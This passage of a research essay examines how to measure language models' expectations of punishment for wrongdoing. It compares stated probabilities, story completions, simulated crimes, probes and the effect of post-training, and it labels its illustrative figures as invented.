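The fall looks like a failure to understand strangers, but F1 also falls when sanctions become rarer. If everyone who didn't expect inaction expected a sanction, and the majority labels split in the same proportions as the individual answers, a program that always answered "sanction" would do this well:

| | Close ties | Weak ties | Strangers |
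| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sanctions | 78% | 62% | 40% |
| F1 from always predicting a sanction | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Models' average F1 (higher version) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.48 |

The program's score falls by about as much as the models' scores did, although the program always gives the same answer. The calculation is rough, because a few raters chose praise or celebration and majority voting changes the shares. Still, it suggests that the falling scores are weak evidence about harshness and that the distribution of reactions is more informative.

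Two models with similar F1 scores can also make opposite errors. In the comparison for strangers, which seems to concern emotions rather than sanctions, Claude had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.73, while Llama had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.96. Llama predicted nearly all the condemnation found in the human data, but also predicted it in many cases where there was none. Claude missed more of the condemnation but produced fewer false positives.

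The two-way grouping also hides some of the harshness. If people expect a coworker to gossip about James and a model predicts that the coworker will shout at him, the model's answer counts as correct because both are sanctions. Raters also often disagreed with one another, so six opinions are a weak basis for a single correct answer. Rai and colleagues allow for this by scoring each rater against the others, which gives a realistic upper limit for the models' scores.

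### Harsher than people say, or harsher than people are?

These comparisons all use human judgments about scenarios, and Rai and colleagues concede that people may expect too much punishment. If so, models that expect more punishment than the raters do would be even further from reality. Studies of actual behaviour have more mixed results.

Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, surveyed 257 Dutch adults every day for two weeks about wrongs they had encountered. In 1,236 daily reports, participants told someone else about the behaviour 44% of the time, confronted the offender 35% of the time and avoided the offender 35% of the time, and these responses could overlap. Participants were more likely to confront offenders they valued, and to gossip about or avoid those they didn't. Confrontation was much rarer when one stranger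 wronged another. The American raters predicted a similar pattern.

However, 44% is a high rate of gossip. Participants may have reported mainly the wrongs that annoyed them, and many were victims, which made confrontation much more likely. Even so, a model that expects a lot of gossip about a coworker could be closer to real life than the gap between its answers and the raters' suggests.

Observed behaviour avoids the problem of self-report. In *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016), actors dropped litter in front of lone passengers at two railway stations in Cologne. About 15% of the passengers told the actor off, whether the litter was a coffee cup or a large bag of rubbish. The raters in NormReact expected strangers to confront the offender 8% of the time. The situations differ, and a lone passenger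 can't leave it to someone else to object, but the comparison gives no sign that the raters expected too much confrontation.

The eight reactions don't include withholding help, which many passengers in the same experiment seem to have used as a punishment. In half of the trials, the actor dropped some books after littering, and only 12 to 13% of passengers helped her. In an earlier experiment at the same location, 43% had helped a woman who hadn't littered. Most of the passengers who saw the litterer drop her books said nothing to her, so an observer using the eight reactions might well have recorded "do nothing" for them.

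Views on how to respond to wrongdoing also vary by country. *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* reports that people in countries with higher median incomes tend to find gossip a more appropriate response. Stockholm University, summarising this research, adds that people in most countries thought it best not to react to minor violations. A model's expectations about gossip could therefore be too harsh by American standards but about right by another country's, though these findings concern what people think should be done, not what they do.

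The claim that models expect a harsher world also looks weaker for crimes. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a burglary, assault or fraud. The crimes had four levels of severity, and the culprit was a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative of the witness. The models answered yes about half the time when asked "Do people report it in that situation?", but over 90% of the time both when asked whether reporting is right and when asked "Do you report it?". In one scenario, the witness's best friend forces open the doors of a house to steal valuables. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him is right but that people don't do it, because of loyalty.

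The predicted reporting rate fell as the relationship between witness and culprit got closer, while in NormReact people close to an offender were the most likely to confront them. Both results are plausible, since a burglar's sister might shout at him and still not call the police.

Each answer was a yes or a no, so the 50% isn't a forecast that half of witnesses report. The comparison with people is also weak, because the four annotators who judged 80 of the cases decided whether each crime *should* be reported. The models' predictions of what people do differed from those judgments by 23 percentage points on average. The results do establish that these models don't assume everyone will enforce the rules. The safest version of Rai and colleagues' conclusion is the narrow one that six chat models expected more gossip and confrontation over everyday wrongs than American raters did.

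A model can answer "do people" and "do you" questions differently, so when it plays a witness in a simulation, it may report crimes that it predicts real witnesses would ignore. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) includes a game in which players contribute to a common pot and can pay to punish each other. The median model bought punishment in 97% of runs, but Qwen3 8B and 14B never did. The option to punish raises contributions in human experiments, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed the comparison. The models that spent most on punishment had the largest falls. So a model's readiness to punish doesn't show that it expects punishment and acts accordingly when it plays a potential offender.

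### Working backwards from a simulated crime

To study the offender's side, a researcher can have the model play the burglar and see whether he breaks in. If he expects to be caught, he should be less willing to do it. *Law in Silico*, the simulation of crime in four countries, shows how much researchers can learn from this indirect method.

Wang and colleagues gave a model the profile of a citizen, including age, sex, education, income, drug use and gang involvement. They then described a tempting situation with three options, and the model replied with one letter. They repeated this for 10,000 citizens. In the theft scene, the citizen sees a Hermès bag in a shop window and can borrow money for it, steal it or walk away. The optional line about punishment, the "punishment impression", had these levels for theft:

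| Level | Consequence of stealing the bag |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None expected |
| 1 | A warning or small fine |
| 2 | A few months in jail and a fine |
| 3 | One to two years in prison and significant fines |
| 4 | Three to seven years in prison and a permanent record |
| 5 | More than seven years, large fines and social exclusion |

When Qwen2.5 72B played citizens of a developed country, crime reached zero at level 3 for theft, assault and prostitution. Wang and colleagues interpreted the crime rate without the line by finding the level that gave the most similar rate. For prostitution in one developing country where it is legal, that was level 0. They conclude that the model had picked up the country's tolerance of sex work from the description of its society.

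The idea behind the comparison is good, and it would work better with stated chances of arrest. Suppose a model plays 1,000 men outside the empty house, with these invented results:

| What the prompt says about arrest | Share who break in |
| --- | --- |
| 0% chance | 40% |
| 5% chance | 22% |
| 10% chance | 12% |
| 20% chance | 4% |
| 50% chance | 0% |
| Nothing | 9% |

The 9% for men who heard nothing about arrest lies between the 12% for a 10% chance of arrest and the 4% for a 20% chance. Drawing a straight line between those two results gives 10 + 10 × (12 − 9)/(12 − 4), so these men behave as if they put the chance of arrest at about 14%.

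This works only if the added line changes the expected chance of arrest and nothing else. But any mention of arrest might make a model more cautious. If mentioning arrest cut burglary by a quarter at every stated chance, the shares without this effect would be 16% at a 10% chance of arrest and 5.3% at a 20% chance, and the estimate would rise to about 17%. The line can also carry other information. In Wang and colleagues' bar scene, where the citizen can hit a stranger with a bottle, level 0 describes bar fights as common, which suggests that such violence is normal as well as unpunished.

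A match with level 0 is especially hard to interpret because a citizen who thinks about punishment and expects none behaves just like one who never thinks about it. The prostitution result fits both explanations. To tell them apart, a researcher could add a neutral instruction to consider the consequences. If the crime rate then fell, the citizens probably hadn't been considering the consequences before.

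Crime rates near zero are also a problem. Without the punishment line, Qwen's theft rate in one developing country was 0.03%, or three thieves among 10,000 citizens. In the developed country, crime was already at zero by level 3, so the method can't distinguish a strong expectation of punishment from a very strong one.

### Why motives matter

The simplest model of the burglar's choice is that he breaks in if the goods are worth more to him than the expected cost of arrest:

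*b* > *p* × *c*, or equivalently *p* < *b*/*c*

Here *b* is the value of the laptop and jewellery to him, *c* is what an arrest would cost him, and *p* is his estimate of the chance of arrest. If the goods are worth £600 to him and an arrest would cost him £3,000, he breaks in if he thinks the chance of arrest is below 20%. If he is desperate and the goods are worth £1,500 to him, he breaks in if he thinks it is below 50%. Someone who sees him force the door but doesn't know his motives can't tell which limit applies.

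The same problem affects crime rates. If 10% of simulated men break in, they might expect a 14% chance of arrest and few of them want the goods much, or they might expect a 40% chance and many are desperate. Comparing the same men with and without a stated chance of arrest helps because *b* and *c* stay the same. But Wang and colleagues' levels change *c*. A 14% chance of losing £3,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of £420, so a match with "minor consequences" could mean a likely small penalty or an unlikely large one. The same ambiguity appears in their explanation of their theft result, which mentions the light penalties for shoplifting in the developed country and adds, in brackets, that the thief probably won't be caught.

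The prompts also supply much of the motive. The theft scene opens with "I crave luxury and status", regardless of the citizen's profile, and in the bar scene the citizen has already grabbed the bottle. *CrimeMind* (2025), a simulation of urban crime, defines its criminal agents in the prompt as "very likely to commit a crime". A high crime rate in such a simulation does not necessarily come from a low expectation of punishment.

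A citizen's profile affects the theft rate even when the scene is fixed. In the developed country, with no punishment line, 18% of Qwen's unemployed citizens stole the bag, compared with 0.4% of those with jobs. The rate was 41% for citizens with gang connections and 1% for the rest. The model may have treated the unemployed as wanting the bag more, as having less to lose from prison, or as less likely to be caught. Only the last is a sanction expectation. The model may also associate unemployment with theft without weighing any consequences.

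A simulated person's behavior also depends on what they consider before acting. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce an experiment in which people trusted others more if they had paid to punish a selfish player. The simulated players showed this pattern only after the researchers had them reason explicitly about their partner. They then sent 22% more money to punishers than to non-punishers. Likewise, a simulated burglar could have a reasonable estimate of the risk of being caught but not use it, because nothing in the prompt leads him to think about the police.

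A better design would state how much the goods are worth to the man and how much he would lose if arrested, then vary both along with the chance of arrest. If doubling the value of the goods doesn't affect how often he breaks in, the model isn't weighing gains against risks, and a figure like 14% has little meaning. If his choices respond sensibly to these changes, the researcher can ask him for the chance of arrest in a separate conversation and check whether his answer is close to the 14% implied by his behaviour.

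## How much the answer depends on wording and method

In the examples so far, the burglar's chance of punishment was 46% from comparing endings, 14% from asking for a number and 79% from counting resolved stories. Those figures are invented, but gaps of that size are plausible. The methods may give different results for every crime or only for burglary, or the gap may come from an unusual description of the break-in. A single experiment can distinguish these explanations if it varies the crime, the wording and the method together.

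### Separating the sources of variation

The researcher writes perhaps 40 vignettes (short descriptions of a wrong), each in five wordings that keep the facts the same. All 200 texts go through all three methods, several times where the method involves chance. The score *y*, from 0 to 100, for one text under one method on one repeat is then

*y* = overall mean + method + vignette + wording + (vignette × method) + (wording × method) + repeat

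Each term after the mean is a departure from what the earlier terms would predict. If the terms are independent, their variances add, so within any one method

total variance = σ²(vignette) + σ²(wording) + σ²(vignette × method) + σ²(wording × method) + σ²(repeat)

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, fits a formula of this kind with extra terms for the model and its randomness setting. *Brittlebench* (2026) has a shorter one, with terms for the item, the change in wording and the run, and proves it equivalent to a standard analysis of variance, so ordinary statistical software can estimate all the terms.

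These invented results are for stated numbers:

| Source | Variance | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vignette | 90 | 30% |
| Wording | 40 | 13% |
| Vignette × method | 110 | 37% |
| Wording × method | 20 | 7% |
| Repeat | 40 | 13% |

The vignette share reflects differences between crimes on which the methods agree, for example that murder is riskier than burglary. A large wording share would mean that the score depends on how each crime is described, so a study with one text per crime could easily rank the crimes wrongly. A large vignette-by-method share would mean that the methods disagree about which crimes are risky. If fraud ranks above burglary in stated numbers but below it in stories, there is no single expectation to report, and the researcher should report each method's results separately.

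A constant gap between methods is less of a problem. If stories score 60 points higher than stated numbers for every crime, the two methods differ only in level, and the gap goes into the method term, which isn't in the table. Differences in spread are more awkward. If likelihoods ran from 10 to 90 across the 40 crimes and stated numbers from 5 to 25, with the crimes in the same order, the vignette-by-method term would still be large, so it is worth comparing the rankings as well.

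The variances in the table also imply that spreading a fixed number of calls over more wordings reduces error more than repeating one wording. With 50 calls per vignette, using one wording 50 times leaves an error variance of 40 + 20 + 40/50 = 60.8, or a standard error of 7.8 points. Five wordings with ten calls each give (40 + 20)/5 + 40/50 = 12.8, or 3.6 points. Fifty wordings with one call each would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. Adding wordings or calls doesn't reduce the vignette-by-method term, which has a standard deviation of 10.5 points, because that term reflects differences in what the methods measure rather than error within a method.

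On a multiple-choice test, Messing found that asking each question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of calls to ask new questions, then new wordings once the questions ran out. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) splits the variation in responses into differences in what a person wants, differences in how they phrase it, and differences between repeated answers. It used 25 responses per phrasing and found the same overall pattern with fewer.

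We don't know how much of the variance in measures of expected punishment would come from wording. When three models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, Messing found that wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and another 12.4% came from judges responding differently to the same wordings. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), where seven models scored the same texts, differences between the texts explained 74% of the variation in scores for sentiment but only 34.4% on average across everything measured. Story endings also have to be coded, so a story-completion study that uses models as coders should use at least two and include a term for the coder in its statistical analysis.

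Studies that measure how much a model's answers vary need to account for refusals. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) separates noise across 10 random seeds from noise across 30 prompt variants (three tones by ten persona wordings), and treats the noise as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers. Recording it as zero would make a model that always refuses to discuss burglary look perfectly stable.

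### Which wordings ask the same question

Some changes of wording should make no difference to the answer, and others should. These are the ones most likely to matter for punishment:

| Choice | Two versions | Why the answer could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genre | "Rain fell on the empty street" or "Police are appealing for witnesses" | Detectives in fiction usually succeed, while police appeal for witnesses when they haven't |
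| Viewpoint | The burglar's or the owner's | The owner may never learn who did it, and a burglar telling his own story may be boasting or confessing |
| Country | None, or a named one | Police and courts differ, and so do a model's stereotypes about them |
| Generality | "What happens next?" or "What usually happens?" | The first asks for one event in one story, the second for a rate |
| Order of options | Arrest listed first or last | It shouldn't, but models often favour a position or a letter |

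Only the variation in the last row is pure noise. A model should give a higher figure for a country whose police solve more burglaries, so counting that change as instability would be a mistake. Under Messing's rule, variants belong together only if they share the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. By that rule, country and generality should be separate factors in the design, each with its own term. Genre and viewpoint are harder to classify. They change the kind of text but not the facts of the break-in, so I would make them separate factors too.

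The order of options is the easiest to deal with, since the researcher can average the results over every order. This is worth doing because, in earlier work cited by Messing, minor reorderings of the answers moved models by up to eight places in a ranking. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that three open models playing simple games consistently preferred particular action letters, which partly explained their bad moves.

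The result also depends on whose answer the model gives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, put survey questions about values to 18 models and compared the answers with those of real respondents. The models leaned slightly towards the kinder or more socially approved answer, averaging 52.7% on a measure where 50% would match people. Three of the models then answered under three framings. The lean was largest when the model answered as itself, smaller when it played a described person, and smallest when it predicted which option that person would choose. Letting models reason first reduced the lean, and translating the questions into Chinese changed its size but not its direction.

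If the aim is to simulate people, this favours asking "What would a typical resident of this town expect to happen?" over "What do you expect?" in the burglary example. But the approved answer is less obvious for punishment than for most survey questions. A kind answer might be that the owner gets justice or that the man gets a second chance, so it is hard to say whether a lean towards approved answers would raise or lower the number.

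### A writer's outlook

Instructions about tone can change which elements a model picks for a story while barely changing the usual summary statistics. In *Narrative Landscape*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 200 possible story elements, covering events, style, characters and setting, and had them pick 20 for a story. In one experiment, GPT-5 did this both as a "hopeful writer" whose characters find redemption and as a "cynical writer" who thinks good intentions can always backfire.

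Consistency, measured as the overlap between the choices in two runs, was 0.337 for the hopeful writer and 0.324 for the cynical one, which means about 10 of the 20 elements were the same in each case. Variety was also nearly the same, at 39.9 and 41.0. But the two writers chose from sharply different parts of the list. A researcher who compared only consistency under the two instructions would have concluded that the instruction made no difference.

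GPT-5 only planned these stories, and Jung and colleagues don't report whether the elements included anyone being punished. It also isn't obvious what either writer would do with the burglar. The hopeful one might have him return the laptop, and the cynical one might have the police arrest the wrong man. A third instruction, for a "safety-oriented" writer, included "unambiguous closure", which would probably reduce the number of unresolved endings, whatever its effect on the other endings.

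### Something you learned, or something someone said

*Hearsay or Fact?* is the most careful measurement of a single change in wording. Jhang described an everyday situation to models and asked how likely a further statement about it was. In separate calls, Jhang added one piece of information that made the statement either more or less likely, and introduced it with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In the case of a burglary, this is the difference between learning that a camera filmed the man's face and hearing somebody say that it did.

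| Model | Average change in the right direction, "learned" | Reduction with "someone said" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 points | 2.0 points |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 points | 4.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 points |

Jhang tested 15 model configurations, and "someone said" significantly reduced the change in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points. Some reduction is sensible because hearsay is weaker evidence, but the models did more than discount the information. The share of answers that moved the wrong way also rose in all three models in the table, for example from 16% to 22% in OLMo.

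The discount for hearsay also depended on its direction. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay that made the statement less likely lowered the probability by 16.5 points instead of 24.7, while hearsay that made it more likely lost only 2.6 points of its effect. For OLMo, only favourable information lost any effect. This pattern was noticed after the fact, not in a planned test. If it carried over to vignettes about wrongdoing, "someone said he wore gloves" and "someone said a camera filmed him" would be discounted by different amounts, and the model would determine which was discounted more. A vignette should therefore state its facts directly unless it is meant to test hearsay.

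Jhang also compared asking for one number with asking for five weighted estimates. With one number, 25% to 42% of the answers from these three models were at most 5% or at least 95%. With five estimates, that share fell to between 4% and 14%. This looks like an improvement for most questions, but some crimes have arrest rates of around 5%, and for those, asking for five estimates could make a correct answer too high.

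It also made the models less responsive to new information. The drop was large for OLMo, whose answer moved 6.3 points instead of 20.0, but small for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose answer moved 22.8 points instead of 25.3. The way the five estimates were combined mattered too. For gpt-oss-120b, a plain average moved 5.9 points less than the single number did, the weighted average 2.3 points less, and the estimate with the most weight 1.7 points more. By comparison, having two small OpenAI models write a few sentences of reasoning first lowered their stated probabilities by only about 2 points on average.

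The dataset records only the direction in which these answers should have moved, so the correct size of the change is unknown. The results show that a difference of 5 or 10 points between two studies of burglary could come from the format alone, but they don't show which format is more accurate.

### Direct probabilities and prompted judgments

Earlier research also examined whether methods agree. In 2023, many researchers were testing what language models know about language by asking them. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared the models' answers with the probabilities they assigned. It tested three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, all long since superseded.

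The researchers ran four experiments. In the one closest to the burglary, they gave a model the words "The archer released the" and compared the probabilities it assigned to "arrow" and "interview". They also asked it, in three different ways, which word was more likely to come next. The other experiments covered predicting the last word of a sentence, judging one sentence's grammar, and choosing the more grammatical of two sentences.

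The direct probabilities nearly always did at least as well as the prompted answers. The exceptions included the larger GPT models on the archer sentences. The two kinds of measurement correlated, but more weakly as the task became less like predicting the next word and as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

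Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, drew another explanation from research on children. Just as a child may fail a test because the question is confusing, a model may fail because it has to interpret an instruction, access its own predictions and report them in the right format. They found that the performance gap between demanding and undemanding tests was larger for smaller models and for models earlier in training. If a small model gives a strange percentage for the burglary but its continuation likelihoods look reasonable, the demands of the test are one of the first things to suspect.

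Likelihoods are not necessarily the better measure of sanction expectations. When a model is asked "What word is most likely to come next?", its own next-word probabilities are the right answer by definition, so any mismatch is a failure to report them. But "Out of 100 such burglaries, in how many do the police arrest someone?" is a question about burglaries. A model may be right both to give "He was arrested." a high probability, because people write about arrests, and to answer 14.

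### Ratings, probes and free text in the whistleblower study

Wu and Shi have come closest to the comparison this subject needs, though they studied motives rather than expected punishment. Their study uses ratings, readings from inside the model and free text. In the main scenario, Dr Bauer learns of a colleague's billing fraud. Depending on the version, Bauer either tells nobody or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. For each version, Gemma 4 12B played 200 described people and rated twelve statements about Bauer's motives from 1 to 6, with three statements for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

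At this stage, Wu and Shi took the probabilities the model gave to the digits 1 to 6 at the point where its answer would begin, without having it write anything. They averaged the digits, weighted by those probabilities. They also applied a linear probe for the motive in question to the model's internal activity from the same pass. They had trained the probes on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differed only in why the person acted. They then put both measures on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite.

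These are the results when Bauer reported to the authorities:

| Motive | Probe | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Only the first two gaps are outside the margin of error. The rating for duty was even higher than the model's rating of texts that said outright that somebody acted from duty. Wu and Shi take this to mean that the model exaggerates good motives when it reports them, and that it rates bad motives low because it represents little of them, not because it is hiding them.

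That interpretation depends on the probes detecting a bad motive when there is one. They did detect intent to harm, since adding a sentence that gave Bauer a grudge raised the probe reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. The evidence that they detect self-interest is weaker. A sentence about Bauer and the colleague competing for a job raised the rating by 0.50 but the probe reading by only 0.03, with a margin of error that runs up to 0.32. The probe may miss self-interest that the text implies but doesn't state, in which case its agreement with the low rating is weaker evidence.

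For the free text, Wu and Shi switched to a similar case because an earlier study had collected people's answers about it in their own words. Stephan works for an insurance company and learns that colleagues have misled customers. Gemma completed the sentence "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to" 100 times for each version, and another model coded the answers with their sources hidden. People mentioned wanting to harm or embarrass the colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers, and Gemma did so in at most 1%. When the story included a grudge, Gemma mentioned it in 55% to 93% of completions. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair instead left the figure at 7% or below, so the increase came from the grudge rather than the extra text.

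The ratings, the probe and the free text all lead to the same conclusion about bad motives, but the ratings and the free text differ on duty. Gemma rated duty above the human level when Bauer went to the authorities, but mentioned it in only 35% of its free-text completions, compared with 72% to 74% of people's answers. It mostly wrote about concern for others. A model rates each motive separately, so it can agree with all of them, whereas in a short completion, writing about one motive tends to leave less room for another. The change of scenario could also explain some of the difference.

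The same thing could easily happen with sanctions. Asked about each consequence separately, a model might say that a burglar's arrest, his sister's anger and his neighbours' gossip are all likely, and then write 100 stories in which the sister throws him out and nobody calls the police. Counting arrests in the stories would make the model's stated chance of arrest look far too high, but most of the gap would exist because each story has room for only one consequence.

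Wu and Shi also shifted the model's internal activity along each probed direction to see how its ratings changed. Shifting it towards intent to harm raised that rating to the human level, so the direction influences the answer, but it also raised the ratings for self-interest and concern for others. The probe results come from one 12-billion-parameter model. Four Claude models gave ratings with broadly the same profile, but nobody outside Anthropic can apply probes to their internal activity.

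A version for punishment would need training texts that describe the same crime with different outcomes. The researcher would stop the burglary story at the same word each time, record the probe's output and the model's stated percentage at that point, and then let the model finish the story.

### Whether stated probabilities predict choices

The belief studies give more reason to trust stated numbers. Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the hidden number they inferred for each case predicts choices across framings. The same decision can be framed as a threshold ("act if the chance is above 20%"), as how bad each of two kinds of mistake would be, or as a bet. They fitted their formula to two of these framings and used it to predict choices under the third. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked those choices almost perfectly.

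Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. It should have if these models used one estimate to answer questions and another to make choices.

Weaker models were less consistent. They often needed a higher probability before acting when the action was a bet, even though the stakes were equivalent. The weaker models' results may also make them look better than they are, because Smolin and Wilder used only the cases where a model gave a usable answer to all 16 prompts. For Llama 3.1 70B, 63% of the werewolf cases qualified.

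Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, set a stricter test. If a model's stated probability reflects all the information it has about a patient, someone who knows that probability shouldn't be able to predict the patient's true condition any better by also knowing the model's diagnosis. To apply this to burglary, suppose a model gives a 14% chance of arrest at each of two houses but, when playing the burglar, keeps choosing the one where arrests are in fact rarer. Its choices must be using information that the 14% leaves out.

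Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning on four medical problems. All 16 combinations failed the strict test, but the amount left out was usually small. Knowing the model's decision reduced the error in predicting the true condition by about 5% to 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. In all but one combination, the decisions were at least consistent with a model that leans further towards a diagnosis as the probability it states rises. Wilder worked on both this study and the previous one, so they aren't fully independent.

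Another test was whether the stated probabilities fit together. If there is a 30% chance that a camera filmed the burglar, a 35% chance of arrest if it did and a 5% chance if it didn't, the overall chance of arrest must be 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 5 = 14%. The models broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the real data did, and those that did well on the decision tests followed it no more closely. So a stated 14% can be a decent guide to what a model will do even if the weighted average of its answers about particular cases isn't 14%.

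Sobotka and colleagues are more pessimistic. In four of five comparisons, a probe recovered hidden facts about a game, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the model stated them. Acting optimally on the probes' readings would have raised the models' winnings in about 95% of games. But the researchers trained the probes on the correct answers, so the readings are the best information anyone could extract, and the model may be unable to use it. The main experiments also used the kind of models that did poorly in Smolin and Wilder's study, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, and had them answer with a single letter.

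I think the evidence supports using a strong model's stated percentage as a stand-in for its choices, at least when those choices are simple. The evidence doesn't extend to stories because none of the outputs Smolin and Wilder tested was a piece of writing.

The results for open-ended behaviour are worse. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' self-descriptions with their behaviour on traits designed for language models. The two matched only for verbosity. For responsiveness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with other models' ratings of the behaviour but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, even though the people and the models agreed fairly well (0.59). So if a model states a high chance of punishment and another model codes its stories as full of punishment, the agreement could come from something the two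 models share. This is another reason to have people check the coding.

### Working out why two methods disagree

No published study seems to compare these methods on punishment itself. Even Wang and colleagues, whose simulation comes closest, measured only the citizens' choices. The patterns below are therefore predictions about what a comparison could find, each with explanations that would look the same at first:

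| Pattern | Possible explanations | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low stated number, stories full of punishment | The model knows that fiction punishes more than life does; or it recites a statistic that it doesn't otherwise use | Ask how often *stories* with this opening end in punishment |
| High likelihood for "He was arrested.", low stated number | "Arrested" is related to crime; texts over-report arrests; or the model can't handle the number task | Make the man an invited locksmith; sample longer continuations; ask for percentages with known answers |
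| High stated number, stories in which he escapes | The number reflects what should happen; or informal sanctions crowd out arrest in the stories | Ask separately what should happen; count every sanction in each story |
| Sensible stated number, but the simulated burglar never breaks in | The number doesn't guide choices; or the model avoids playing criminals | Offer a harmless gamble with the same odds and stakes |
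| Methods rank the crimes differently | They measure different things; or there are too few wordings per crime | Repeat with new wordings and see whether the same differences return |

For the second row, using endings that are equally related to the context can rule out relatedness as an explanation for the result. Michaelov and colleagues point out that one older set of test sentences did this with possible and impossible words. "The police found him." and "The police gave up." come closer to this than "He was arrested." and "He bought a boat." because both mention the police.

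The test in the first row takes one extra question. Suppose a model estimates that police arrest someone in 14 of 100 such burglaries, and that the burglar is punished in 80 of 100 short stories that open this way. If the burglar is then punished in 79% of the model's own resolved stories, its estimate for fiction matches what it writes, and the lower arrest figure doesn't conflict with either. If the model answers 14 to both questions and still writes punishment into 79% of its resolved stories, its answers don't fully reflect how it writes, and anyone using it to generate stories should rely on the count from those stories.

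## Base models compared with chat models

To study how post-training affects sanction expectations, researchers can give the burglary story to a base model and the chat model trained from it and count the arrests each writes, but the two models also receive different prompts. The base model continues plain text, while the chat model receives the text inside a template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, usually with an instruction to continue the story. If the chat model writes more arrests, the cause could be its training or the instruction.

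Researchers need to instruct chat models to continue a text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of texts by people and compared the continuations with what the people had written next. The base models continued the texts without an instruction, but the chat models tended to treat the text as a problem to solve, for example by summarising it or answering questions in it, so they needed a prompt asking them to continue in the same style.

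The wording of such a prompt can matter a great deal. Milička and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long system prompt that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. Its grammar and vocabulary shifted so much that the texts resembled those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own texts under the short prompt. They also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat version with a version that continues plain text. On two of the main dimensions of style, the versions differed mostly in fiction and hardly at all in journalism and academic prose. Both versions had some post-training, so this isn't a true comparison of base and chat models, but it suggests that burglary stories may be especially sensitive to the interface.

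### Separating the interface from the training

With a model whose weights are public, a researcher can test all four combinations. These invented figures are the share of resolved stories in which someone punishes the burglar:

| | Plain text | With an instruction to continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 50% | 62% |
| Chat model | 71% | 80% |

Training added 18 points when both models' prompts included the instruction, and 21 when both used plain text. The estimates differ because the instruction added 12 points for the base model but only 9 for the chat model. The usual comparison is between the base model with plain text (50%) and the chat model with the instruction (80%), so the 30-point difference combines the effects of training and the instruction.

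Testing the base model with the instruction is called an interface control. Another option is to compare successive checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved after each stage of training. All the checkpoints after the first can take the same instruction in the same template, so differences between them come from training. A third option is to give the base model a little conversational training so that it can answer questions. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did this for one comparison in *Social Priors*, although the resulting model is no longer quite a base model.

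### Four checkpoints and three collections of stories

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of fiction by base and chat models. It gives each model the same opening and controls for the interface. It tests four successive checkpoints of OLMo 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI: the base model, then the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it towards answers that people or other models prefer, and finally after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers (RLVR).

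The stories came from three collections. The largest has 3,023 short stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. Tell Me a Story has 230 that recruited writers produced from prompts in workshops, and StoryStar has 100 from a website where anyone can publish. Li and colleagues cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences and had every checkpoint write five continuations from each cut. They used the rest of the original story as the human continuation.

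They measured how evenly a story moves between topics by converting each sentence to a vector representing its meaning, finding the distance from each sentence to the next, and dividing the standard deviation of those distances by their average. A story that stays on one subject and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves in equal steps. They also used a classifier to give each sentence one emotion label, and measured how much the continuations differed from one another in style, relative to the human ones.

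These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unevenness of topic | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
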